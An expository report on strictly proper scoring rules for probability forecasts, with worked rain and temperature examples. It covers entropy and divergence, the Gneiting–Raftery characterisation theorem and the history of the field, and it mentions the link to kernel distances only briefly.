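# Strictly proper scoring rules and characteristic kernels: when a kernel distance of zero means two distributions are equal

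## Probability forecasts, scores and distances between distributions

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast with a single number once the outcome is known. For example, if a forecaster puts tomorrow's chance of rain at 30%, the score depends on that 30% and on whether it rains. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasting systems, economists use them to find out what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. A kernel distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Machine-learning researchers use it, among other things, to check whether a generative model's output has the same distribution as the real data it should imitate.

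A badly chosen scoring rule may give a wrong forecast the same average score as the right one. Similarly, a badly chosen kernel may put two different distributions at distance zero. For kernel scores, a large family of scoring rules, these are the same fault, and choosing a suitable kernel prevents it.

### Distributions, densities and samples

A probability distribution gives each event a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, and the set of all outcomes has probability 1. If the outcome is either rain or no rain tomorrow, the probability of rain, p, determines the whole distribution, because a dry day has probability 1 − p. We code the outcome as y = 1 for rain and y = 0 for dry.

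Forecasting tomorrow's noon temperature is more complicated, because the possible values form a continuum and any exact value usually has probability zero. The forecast can instead be a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval. Suppose the forecast is a normal (bell-shaped) density centred on 15 °C with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 3 degrees. Its density at 15 is about 0.133 per degree, so the interval from 14.5 to 15.5 has a probability of roughly 13%. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1. With a standard deviation of a tenth of a degree, the peak would be about 4 per degree.

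The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, is the other common description. Its value at x, F(x), is the probability that the temperature will be at most x. For the same forecast, F(12) is about 0.16 and F(15) is exactly 0.5. Every distribution on the real numbers has a CDF, but some have no density. The extreme case is a point mass, which puts all its probability on a single value. For example, a forecast that gives 15 degrees probability 1 has a CDF that jumps from 0 to 1 at 15.

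The expectation of a quantity is its average over a distribution, with each possible value weighted by its probability. If the chance of rain is 30%, y has expectation 0.3. A sample is a finite set of draws from a distribution, independent unless stated otherwise, and an average over the sample approximates the expectation. A sample of n draws also defines a distribution, called the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each draw. Many forecasts are available only as samples. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observed in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that predictive distributions had spread through statistics mostly as samples from computer simulations.

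Below, P is the forecast distribution and Q is the distribution that the outcomes follow. Nobody can observe Q directly; a weather forecaster, for example, sees only one draw from it, the next day's weather.

### From a score to an expected score

A scoring rule takes a forecast P and an outcome y and returns a number S(P, y). For rain the standard choice is the Brier score, (p − y)². A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set beside it two rules that also work for temperatures. The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is now the forecast density at the temperature that occurred, so it depends on the height of the curve at that one point. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the CDF instead:

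CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. For every threshold x, this takes the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than x, computes the Brier score of that yes-or-no forecast, and adds up the results over all thresholds. A point-mass forecast has no density and so no logarithmic score of this kind, but its CRPS is perfectly well defined.

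A single day's score is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. On a dry day, a forecast of 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, better than the 0.09 for a forecast of 30%. Forecasts are therefore compared by their expected score S(P, Q), the average of S(P, y) when y is drawn from Q. If the chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The true probability has the best expected score of the three. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true distribution always has a better expected score than every other forecast.

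In this report, lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery's paper, whose 2007 journal version is the standard reference, uses the opposite convention and treats scores as rewards for the forecaster to maximise. Multiplying every score by −1 converts one convention to the other and reverses each inequality. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better. They add that such a quantity should really be called a loss function, but that the old name is still used. They also warn that some authors write the outcome before the forecast, and that in much of statistics "score" has an unrelated meaning, the gradient of a log density.

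A forecast can be scored only if the outcome is observed. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a geologist whose opinion decides whether a company drills for oil. If the geologist thinks there is no oil, the company does not drill, so nobody learns whether there was any and there is no y to put into the formula. Scoring rules cannot be used to evaluate such a forecast unless someone drills anyway.

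### Metrics, pseudometrics and divergences

The word "distance" has several meanings for distributions, and the strictest is a metric. A metric is a function d(P, Q) that is never negative, is zero exactly when P = Q, is symmetric, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R).

A pseudometric keeps all of this except that it may be zero for different distributions. For example, the absolute difference between two means is zero for the bell-shaped temperature forecast centred on 15 and the point mass at 15, though only the first allows for a cold day. This distance is adequate for someone who only cares about the mean, but not for someone who wants to know whether two distributions are equal. Several of the papers on kernels call a pseudometric a "semi-metric", a word that other mathematicians use for a distance that need not satisfy the triangle inequality.

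A divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions agree, but it need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality. Scoring rules produce divergences by measuring how much a forecaster loses on average by forecasting P instead of Q when Q is true. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance when rain is impossible loses log 2, about 0.69. If the forecast is instead 0% and the true chance is 50%, the expected loss is infinite, because it rains half the time and the forecast ruled rain out. Gneiting and Raftery point out that an important class of divergences is called "Bregman distances" even though their values can change when P and Q are swapped.

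A symmetric divergence is not necessarily a metric. The squared difference between two rain probabilities is symmetric, but it violates the triangle inequality: the squared difference between 0 and 1 is 1, while those between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1 add up to only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its square root, the absolute difference, satisfies the inequality. Similarly, the kernel distance is the square root of the divergence of a kernel score.

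### Two ways of being close

Total variation is a metric equal to the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, so it is small only when they nearly agree on every event. It runs from 0 to 1, though some papers use a norm that is twice as large. For two rain forecasts with probabilities p and q, it is |p − q|. For bell-shaped temperature forecasts centred on 15 and 16 degrees, each with a spread of 3 degrees, it is about 0.13, and the forecast probabilities differ most for the event that the temperature is below 15.5.

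The forecasts can also be point masses instead of bell curves. Let Pₙ be the point mass at 1/n, so that P₁₀₀ is a forecast of exactly 0.01 degrees, and let P be the point mass at 0. As n grows, Pₙ and P become indistinguishable on any thermometer. But the event "the temperature is exactly 0" has probability 0 under every Pₙ and probability 1 under P, so the total variation distance between Pₙ and P is 1 for every n.

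These forecasts do approach each other in the sense of weak convergence. A sequence Pₙ converges weakly to P if, for every bounded continuous function f, the average of f under Pₙ tends to the average of f under P. For the point masses, these averages are f(1/n) and f(0), and f(1/n) tends to f(0) because f is continuous. The indicator of "exactly 0" is discontinuous, so the definition excludes it.

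Convergence in total variation implies weak convergence, since the averages of f under two distributions can differ by at most twice the largest absolute value of f times their total variation distance. The point masses show that the converse is false. Neither kind of convergence guarantees that the averages of an unbounded function converge. For example, the distribution with probability 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on n converges to the point mass at 0, even in total variation, but its mean is 1 for every n.

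The difference matters to anybody who works with samples. If we draw a million temperatures from the bell curve, the set of those values has probability 1 under their empirical distribution and 0 under the curve, so the total variation distance between the two is 1. It stays at 1 however large the sample, although the empirical distribution converges weakly to the curve (with probability 1) as the sample grows. Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues (2020), in *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies*, give this as the reason to judge kernel distances against weak convergence, because in practice people use these distances to compare sets of discrete observations.

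### Scoring rules from 1950, kernel distances from 1978

Forecasters in Western Australia were attaching rough probabilities to the weather by 1905, but a good way to grade such forecasts came much later. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau took up the problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). He noted that a forecaster who knows the grading system may study how to beat it instead of studying the weather. His score adds the squared errors over all categories, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern version. He applied it to ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and a constant 20% slightly worse at 0.44.

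How much Brier proved is debatable. Savage's 1971 paper called Brier's article the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules, according to Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary that quotes the paper at length. The economist Border, in the 2019 lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, found Brier's argument hard to follow and credited I. J. Good with the first proof, for the logarithmic score. Brier did state, without a derivation, that the best constant forecast is the observed frequency of rain. That is the essential property of his score, with the record of past weather in place of Q, so Savage's credit seems fair even if the proof is missing. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and proposed its method to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately.

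The general theory started with John McCarthy, who in 1956 published a characterisation of all such rules for finitely many outcomes, without proof. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, proved it and extended it to densities. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up, in which a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and wants a payment rule under which he will report what he really believes. McCarthy also mentioned an error that a critic, Gleason, had found in the case of two possible weathers, which McCarthy never went back to.

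Savage's paper came out in the same month, December 1971, and made scoring rules part of the theory of subjective probability. In 1976 Matheson and Winkler's *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* extended scoring rules from discrete outcomes such as rain to continuous ones such as temperature, and the CRPS dates from that paper. Gneiting and Raftery later characterised proper scoring rules for outcomes of any kind and built scoring rules from kernels. They traced the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

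A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two outcomes, and the kernel distance used here is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It has a separate history. Guilbart's 1978 thesis identified the kernels for which the distance goes to zero whenever distributions converge weakly, and constructed some for which the converse also holds. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, he left aside most of the kernels now in use, including the Gaussian, and machine-learning researchers took little notice of the early results. These researchers arrived at the same distance independently from about 2006, when Gretton, Smola and others needed a way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They used the term "characteristic" for kernels that make such a test sound in principle.

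By then forecasters had been asking for strict propriety for half a century. In *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) proved that the score built from a bounded kernel is strictly proper exactly when the kernel is characteristic, and they called their proof rather trivial. The proof requires knowing when an expected score is lowest only at the true distribution, and when a kernel distance is zero only between equal distributions.

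## Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

Let 𝒫 be a class of distributions that contains both the forecasts people may make and the distributions that outcomes may follow. A scoring rule S is proper relative to 𝒫 if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q in 𝒫,

and strictly proper relative to 𝒫 if, in addition, the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, but some may tie with it. Strict propriety rules out the ties. The weaker condition is very weak: a rule that gives every forecast a score of 5 is proper.

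The inequality must hold for every Q in the class because whoever chooses the rule does not know Q. If Q is the forecaster's belief, S(P, Q) is the score she expects from reporting P. A strictly proper rule therefore encourages honesty, because she expects a worse score from any report other than Q.

Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast has the lowest expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent if they differ only in these ways. Brier's original score and the modern one are equivalent.

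### A true chance of 0.7

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster reports a probability p of rain, and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log score is −log p if it rains and −log(1 − p) if it does not. A third candidate is the absolute error, |p − y|. A forecaster who reports 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22, and the other entries below are calculated the same way.

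| Reported chance of rain | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster reports p. The honest report, p = 0.7, minimizes both the expected Brier score and the expected log score. The expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so under this score the forecaster does best by claiming that rain is certain. If the true chance were below 0.5, the expected absolute error would increase with p and the best report would be 0. The absolute error therefore rewards exaggeration, so it is improper.

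The reason is that |p − y| measures the error from the forecast's mean, p. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows that the absolute error is proper if we measure it from the forecast's median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A rain forecast of 0.7 is a distribution on 0 and 1 with mean 0.7 and median 1, so a forecaster graded by |p − y| has an incentive to report 1 instead of 0.7. Lindgren notes that applied work often measures absolute error from the mean. Lindgren expects this to do little harm because the mean and median are usually close, but for yes-or-no events they can be far apart.

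The infinite entry in the table is a common complaint against the log score, since a single outcome that the forecaster had ruled out makes her average penalty infinite, whatever her other forecasts. McCutcheon considers this fair in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, and points out that the penalty grows slowly as the forecast probability falls and becomes infinite only at 0. For an event that the forecaster thought had one chance in a trillion, the penalty is about 40 bits, or 27.6 with natural logarithms.

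### Two proofs

The table covers one true chance and four reports. To prove that the Brier score is strictly proper for rain forecasts, let q be the true chance. The expected score of a report p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q). This is negative when p < q and positive when p > q, so the expected score has a single minimum, at p = q. The expected score equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so a forecast that is 0.1 above or below q raises it by 0.01 above its minimum.

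For the log score the quickest route is Jensen's inequality: the average of the logarithm of a positive quantity is at most the logarithm of its average, and the two are equal only if the quantity is constant. Suppose P and Q have densities p and q, and apply the inequality to the ratio p(y)/q(y), with y drawn from Q. Writing E for the average over these draws,

S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q) = E[log(p(y)/q(y))] ≤ log E[p(y)/q(y)] ≤ log 1 = 0.

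The last inequality holds because E[p(y)/q(y)] is the integral of p over the region where q is positive, which is at most 1. So the honest forecast has the lowest expected score. If another forecast P has the same expected score, the ratio must be constant wherever q is positive and P must put all its probability there, which makes the constant 1 and P equal to Q. The same proof works for rain, with sums instead of integrals. The proof requires S(Q, Q) to be finite, so the class must exclude densities whose own expected log score is infinite.

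### Why the class matters

A scoring formula may be defined for many more distributions than it is proper for. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery always state propriety relative to a class of distributions, and Waghmare and Ziegel include the class in the definition of the scoring rule, as the set of allowed forecasts. A rule that is strictly proper relative to one class is also strictly proper relative to every smaller class, but may not be relative to a larger one.

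The log score for continuous outcomes needs densities. Forecasts of rainfall amounts do not have them in the ordinary sense, because there is usually a positive probability of exactly zero rain. A subtler problem arises when the forecasts have densities but the outcomes do not. Suppose a weather station rounds temperatures to whole degrees. A forecaster can take the probability she would have spread evenly over the degree around 15 and squeeze it into a spike a thousandth of a degree wide at exactly 15, and do the same at every other whole number. Her density at each possible reading is then a thousand times as high, so her log score improves by log 1000, about 6.9, every day. Narrower spikes improve it further, without limit. This does not contradict the proof above, because the true distribution of the rounded temperatures has no density and so lies outside the class the proof covers. Gneiting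 and Raftery report that this problem came up in a prediction contest in 2005, and they suggest treating the possible readings as categories or using a score based on the CDF.

The CRPS is such a score, and it needs a finite mean. If F is the CDF of the forecast and G that of the true distribution, the expected CRPS is

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx,

as Lindgren derives by expanding the square. The forecaster can affect only the first integral, which is zero only when F = G. But the second is infinite if the true distribution has no finite mean. An example is the Cauchy distribution, which has a bell-shaped density with very heavy tails. If outcomes follow it, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, so the honest forecast ties with all the others. Hence the CRPS is proper relative to all distributions on the real line, but strictly proper only relative to those with a finite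 mean.

### Four scores for densities

If it rains, |p − y| equals 1 − p, and if it stays dry it equals p, so the absolute error is 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The counterpart for densities, the linear score −p(y), fails in the same way. Gneiting and Raftery give a counterexample with a normal density, which we can rescale to the temperature forecast centred on 15 °C with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. If that density is correct, the honest forecast has an expected linear score of −0.094. A forecaster who spreads all her probability evenly between 14.7 and 15.3 gets −0.133, which is better, although the temperature will fall outside her range about nine times in ten. Gneiting and Raftery say that a "probability score" meteorologists proposed in 1999, which adds up the forecast density over a neighbourhood of the outcome, resembles the linear score and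 is also improper.

The quadratic, spherical and log scores can each be understood as a correction of the linear score. The Hyvärinen score, which uses slopes, is based on a different idea.

| Score | Formula | Densities for which it is strictly proper |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −2p(y) + ∫ p(x)² dx | those with finite ∫ p(x)² dx |
| Logarithmic | −log p(y) | those with a finite expected log score of their own |
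| Spherical | −p(y) / √(∫ p(x)² dx) | those with finite ∫ p(x)² dx |
| Hyvärinen | (log p)″(y) + ½ ((log p)′(y))² | smooth, positive everywhere, with thin tails |

For categorical outcomes, the first three formulas hold with probabilities replacing densities and sums replacing integrals. The quadratic score is then Brier's score minus 1.

The quadratic score adds a penalty, ∫ p(x)² dx, which is large for a narrow forecast. The expected score is ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx − ∫ q(x)² dx, and only the first integral depends on the forecast p. For the narrow temperature forecast, the penalty is 1.67, so the expected score rises to about 1.40, compared with −0.094 for the honest forecast.

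The spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology in 1964, divides by the square root of the same quantity. This square root is the length of the density viewed as a vector, so the division places every forecast on a sphere of radius 1. The expected score is then minus the length of q times the cosine of the angle between p and q. It is lowest when p and q point in the same direction, which makes them equal because both integrate to 1. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the expected spherical score is −0.762 for an honest report of 0.7, −0.749 for 0.6 and −0.700 for 1.0.

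### The Hyvärinen score

*Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) addresses models whose density is known only up to the constant that makes it integrate to 1. Such models are often easy to write down, but computing or approximating the constant may take a great deal of computation. The log score requires the constant, whereas the Hyvärinen score uses only the slope (log p)′ and the curvature (log p)″. Multiplying p by a constant leaves both unchanged, because it only adds a constant to log p.

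For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the score is −1/s² + (y − m)²/(2s⁴). If the outcomes are normal with mean 15 and standard deviation 3, the expected score is lowest at m = 15 and s = 3, where it is −1/18.

Strict propriety follows in general from an integration by parts. Let a be the slope of log p and b the slope of log q. If the boundary terms vanish,

S(P, Q) = ½ ∫ q(x)(a(x) − b(x))² dx − ½ ∫ q(x) b(x)² dx.

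The forecaster can affect only the first integral, which is zero when log p and log q have the same slope everywhere. Then p is a constant multiple of q, and the constant must be 1.

The boundary terms vanish only for suitable densities. *Proper local scoring rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) requires a density with two continuous derivatives and a slope of log p that tends to 0 far from the centre. Taken literally, this excludes the normal density, because the slope of its logarithm grows without bound. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) gives safer conditions: four continuous derivatives, a density that is positive everywhere, tails that fall faster than any power of x, and a slope of log p that grows no faster than some power of x. The normal and logistic densities and their finite mixtures satisfy these conditions.

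Without the positivity assumption, the Hyvärinen score can fail to be strictly proper. Ehm and Gneiting take a density that is zero at 0 and has one hump on each side. The right hump has the shape x⁵e⁻ˣ and carries probability α, and the left one is its mirror image and carries 1 − α. Changing α multiplies each hump by a constant, so it does not change the slope of log p on either side. A forecast that puts 90% of the probability on positive values therefore has the same Hyvärinen score, at every outcome except 0, as one that puts 50% there. The integration by parts shows why this is possible. If log p and log q have equal slopes, then p is a constant multiple of q on each side, but the two constants can differ if the density reaches zero between the sides.

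### Locality

The log score uses only the forecast density at the value that occurred, while the quadratic and spherical scores also depend on the rest of the forecast through ∫ p(x)² dx. In 1979 the statistician J. M. Bernardo argued that only the probability near the true value should count when we judge a scientist's conclusions. He also proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper score that uses only the outcome y and the forecast density at y has the form −a log p(y) + f(y), where a ≥ 0 is a constant and f depends only on y. Up to equivalence, the log score is therefore the only smooth strictly proper score of this kind.

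McCutcheon gives a short proof for three categories, based on a 1966 result of Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Suppose the score is f(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the category that occurred. If the true probabilities are q₁, q₂ and q₃, a forecast (p₁, p₂, 1 − p₁ − p₂) has expected score

q₁f(p₁) + q₂f(p₂) + q₃f(1 − p₁ − p₂).

Because the rule is proper, the minimum is at p₁ = q₁ and p₂ = q₂, so both partial derivatives are zero there. This gives q₁f′(q₁) = q₃f′(q₃) and q₂f′(q₂) = q₃f′(q₃). These equations hold for all positive true probabilities, so x f′(x) must be constant for x between 0 and 1, which means f(x) is a multiple of log x plus a constant.

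The proof fails with two categories. The probability of the category that occurred then determines the whole forecast, so every score is local. The only condition left is x f′(x) = (1 − x) f′(1 − x), which the Brier score, with f(x) = (1 − x)², satisfies. McCutcheon also shows that for three or more categories we need only assume that f is strictly decreasing, because strict propriety then implies that f is smooth. For two categories he constructs a strictly proper score that jumps at 1/3 and 2/3.

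Whether a score should be local is disputed. McCutcheon defends locality with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands tails. Amy gives heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six the probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and Beatrice gives them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. In Brier's original form, where lower is better, Amy scores 0.14 and Beatrice 0.135. Beatrice does better only because of how she divided the probability of tails between the two die results, even though nobody rolled the die. Under the log score they tie, because both gave heads a probability of 0.7.

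Atmospheric scientists, however, have argued that a forecast should get credit for placing probability close to the outcome. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, gives an example with three ordered categories. The outcome is the third category, and one forecaster was certain of the first while another was certain of the second. The log score is infinite for both. The Brier score is also equal for both, which shows that a score can ignore distance even if it is not local. The CRPS takes distance into account, so it gives the second forecaster a better score. McCutcheon's argument seems strong for unordered categories but weaker for temperatures, where most people would find a forecast that is one degree out more useful than one that is twenty degrees out.

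A weaker notion of locality allows the score to also depend on derivatives of the density at the outcome. The Hyvärinen score uses the first two derivatives, so it is local of order 2. Parry and colleagues describe a large class of such rules and show that they exist for every even order but no odd order. According to *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014), each of these rules is a linear combination of the log score and a rule that does not require the normalising constant.

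### Proper but not strictly proper

Parry and colleagues set out a general way to make proper scoring rules from any decision that depends on the outcome. The score is the loss from taking the action that would be best on average if the forecast were true. For example, if carrying an umbrella has a loss of 1 and getting wet has a loss of 4, the best action is to carry the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 0.25. If the true chance is 0.7, all forecasts above 0.25 have an expected loss of 1 and all those below it have an expected loss of 2.8. Forecasting the true distribution never has a higher expected loss than another forecast, because it leads to the action that is best on average. But forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 lead to the same action and so get the same score, which means this rule is not strictly proper.

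The zero-one score, or misclassification loss, has the same weakness. It is 0 if the category with the highest forecast probability occurs and 1 otherwise. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected score of 0.30. Exaggerating the chance of rain therefore leaves the forecaster's expected score unchanged, whereas it would improve her expected score under the absolute error.

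For temperatures, the most familiar rule of this type is the squared error of the forecast mean, (m_P − y)², where m_P is the mean of P. Its expected value is the variance of Q plus (m_P − m_Q)², so reporting P instead of Q raises the expected score by the squared difference between their means (Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules*). Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 15 and standard deviation 3. Forecasting that distribution gives an expected score of 9, but so does forecasting a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 10, even though the wider forecast gives a 7% chance of frost and the true one practically none. If the distributions in the class differ only in location, the mean determines the distribution and the squared error is strictly proper.

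Adding the forecast variance to the squared error as a penalty for vagueness makes the score improper, as Gneiting and Raftery show, and as Lindgren does too. Statisticians have used a criterion of this form to choose between models. In the temperature example, the honest forecast has an expected score of 9 + 9 = 18, but a point mass at 15 has variance 0 and an expected score of 9.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score, from 1999, handles the variance correctly. For a forecast with mean m and variance v it is

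log v + (y − m)²/v.

If the true mean and variance are m_Q and v_Q, the expected score of a forecast with mean m and variance v is log v + (v_Q + (m_Q − m)²)/v. For any v, this is lowest at m = m_Q. The derivative with respect to v is then 1/v − v_Q/v², which is zero only at v = v_Q. For vectors, the score is the log determinant of the forecast's covariance matrix plus the squared error weighted by the inverse of that matrix. It is equivalent to the log score of a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the forecast, so it is strictly proper if all the distributions in the class are normal.

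Outside such a class, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a normal distribution with mean 15 and standard deviation 3 has the same mean and variance as a forecast that gives probability one half to exactly 12 degrees and one half to exactly 18. The two forecasts therefore get the same score whatever the temperature turns out to be. If the normal distribution is the truth, both have an expected score of 1 + log 9, about 3.20. Yet the chance of a temperature between 13 and 17 degrees is about 50% under the normal distribution and zero under the two-point forecast.

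Kernel scores can also be proper without being strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery note that the energy score is strictly proper when its exponent lies strictly between 0 and 2, on any class of distributions for which the average of the distance raised to that exponent is finite. At exponent 2, it becomes the squared error of the mean.

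## Entropy and divergence of a scoring rule

If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.22. An honest forecaster expects 0.21, because nobody can predict such weather perfectly. The remaining 0.01 is the price of the wrong forecast. Every proper scoring rule allows the same split. The entropy of the score is H(P) = S(P, P), the expected score of a forecast that is true, and the divergence is

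d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q),

the expected loss from forecasting P when Q is true. The expected score is therefore H(Q) + d(P, Q), provided that H(Q) is finite. A scoring rule compares a distribution with a single outcome, but its divergence compares two whole distributions.

Since d = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q), a scoring rule is proper exactly when d is never negative, and strictly proper exactly when d is also zero only for P = Q. The squared error of the forecast mean is proper but not strictly proper, because its divergence is (m_P − m_Q)², which is zero whenever the two means agree, even if P and Q differ.

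Adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome to the score changes the entropy but not the divergence, because it adds the same amount to S(P, Q) and S(Q, Q), which cancels in their difference. Multiplying the score by a positive constant multiplies both the entropy and the divergence by that constant.

### Tangents to the entropy curve

The entropy of the Brier score for rain is q(1 − q). Plotted against the true chance q, it is an arch that is zero at both ends and reaches 0.25 in the middle. Now consider a forecaster who reports 0.6 whatever the truth. She scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry, so her expected score is

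0.16q + 0.36(1 − q) = 0.36 − 0.2q.

This is a straight line that touches the arch at q = 0.6, where both have height 0.24, and lies above it everywhere else. At q = 0.7 the line has height 0.22 and the arch 0.21, and the gap is the loss of 0.01.

Each report has its own line, the tangent to the arch at that report. The ends of the line give the score itself: the height at q = 0 is the score on a dry day, and the height at q = 1 is the score on a rainy one. This suggests a way to construct scoring rules. Take any smooth concave curve H, meaning one that never lies below the straight line joining two of its points, and let the score of a report p be the height of the tangent at p:

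S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) and S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p).

A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the resulting rule is proper. For the Brier entropy, the slope H′(p) is 1 − 2p, and the formulas recover the Brier scores (1 − p)² and p².

Ties occur where the curve has a straight stretch. In the umbrella example, going without an umbrella has an expected loss of 4q and carrying one has a loss of 1, so the entropy is the smaller of 4q and 1. It rises to 1 at q = 0.25 and then stays flat, so all reports above 0.25 share one horizontal tangent. At the corner, q = 0.25, many lines touch the curve without crossing it, and the rule's designer can pick any of them.

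### The characterisation theorem

The same construction works for outcomes of any kind. Suppose that the class 𝒫 contains every mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q of its members, with λ between 0 and 1. A function H on 𝒫 is concave if

H(λP + (1 − λ)Q) ≥ λH(P) + (1 − λ)H(Q),

and strictly concave if the inequality is strict whenever P ≠ Q and 0 < λ < 1. A function h_P of the outcome replaces the slope. It is a supergradient of H at P if, for every Q in 𝒫,

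H(Q) ≤ H(P) + ∫ h_P dQ − ∫ h_P dP,

where ∫ h_P dQ is the average of h_P(y) over outcomes drawn from Q. As Q varies, the right-hand side is the counterpart of the tangent line: it equals H at P and is nowhere below it.

A scoring rule is regular if H(P) is always finite and S(P, Q) is never −∞. It may be +∞, as the log score sometimes is. The theorem, in the general form due to Gneiting and Raftery, is that a regular scoring rule is proper if and only if

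S(P, y) = H(P) + h_P(y) − ∫ h_P dP

for some concave function H with supergradients h_P. It is strictly proper if and only if H is strictly concave.

To prove that such a rule is proper, we average the formula over outcomes drawn from Q. This gives the right-hand side of the supergradient inequality, so S(P, Q) ≥ H(Q). Setting Q = P gives S(P, P) = H(P), so H is the entropy of the score. The inequality is therefore S(P, Q) ≥ S(Q, Q), which is the definition of a proper rule.

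For the converse, start from a regular proper rule and take H(P) = S(P, P) and h_P(y) = S(P, y). The last two terms of the formula then become S(P, y) − H(P), so the formula holds. The supergradient inequality becomes H(Q) ≤ S(P, Q), which is propriety again. To show that H is concave, let M be the mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q. Expected scores average over the true distribution, so

H(M) = λS(M, P) + (1 − λ)S(M, Q) ≥ λH(P) + (1 − λ)H(Q).

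If the rule is strictly proper, this inequality is strict for 0 < λ < 1 and P ≠ Q, because M then differs from both P and Q. Conversely, suppose that the rule is proper and H is strictly concave, but S(P, Q) = H(Q) for some P ≠ Q. Let M now be the midpoint of P and Q. Then S(P, M) = ½H(P) + ½H(Q), which is at least H(M) by propriety but less than H(M) by strict concavity. This is a contradiction, so the rule is strictly proper.

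Savage called his own version, for finitely many outcomes, "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous one.

The last term of the formula is easy to overlook. For the Brier entropy, one supergradient is 1 − 2p if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Used directly as a score, it has the expected value q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at p = 1 for every positive q, so a forecaster who gave rain any chance would claim that it is certain. Adding H(p) and subtracting the average p(1 − 2p) makes the score proper. Border discusses the same problem. Because probabilities add up to 1, adding the same constant to every component of a supergradient gives another supergradient, and most of these are not proper scores. He avoids the problem by extending the entropy to vectors that do not add up to 1, and says that he did not at first see the point of doing so.

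### Building a new score

Suppose we want a rule for rain forecasts that punishes errors more heavily when rain is likely. We can choose H(p) = p − p³, whose second derivative, −6p, is negative for every positive p. Its slope is 1 − 3p², so the tangent formulas give

S(p, 1) = (1 − p)²(1 + 2p) and S(p, 0) = 2p³.

This rule is strictly proper by the theorem, and its divergence is (p − q)²(2p + q). If the true chance is 0.7, the divergence is 0.019 for a report of 0.6 and 0.023 for a report of 0.8. If the true chance is 0.1, the divergence for a report of 0.2 is only 0.005. Under the Brier score, the divergence is 0.01 in all three cases.

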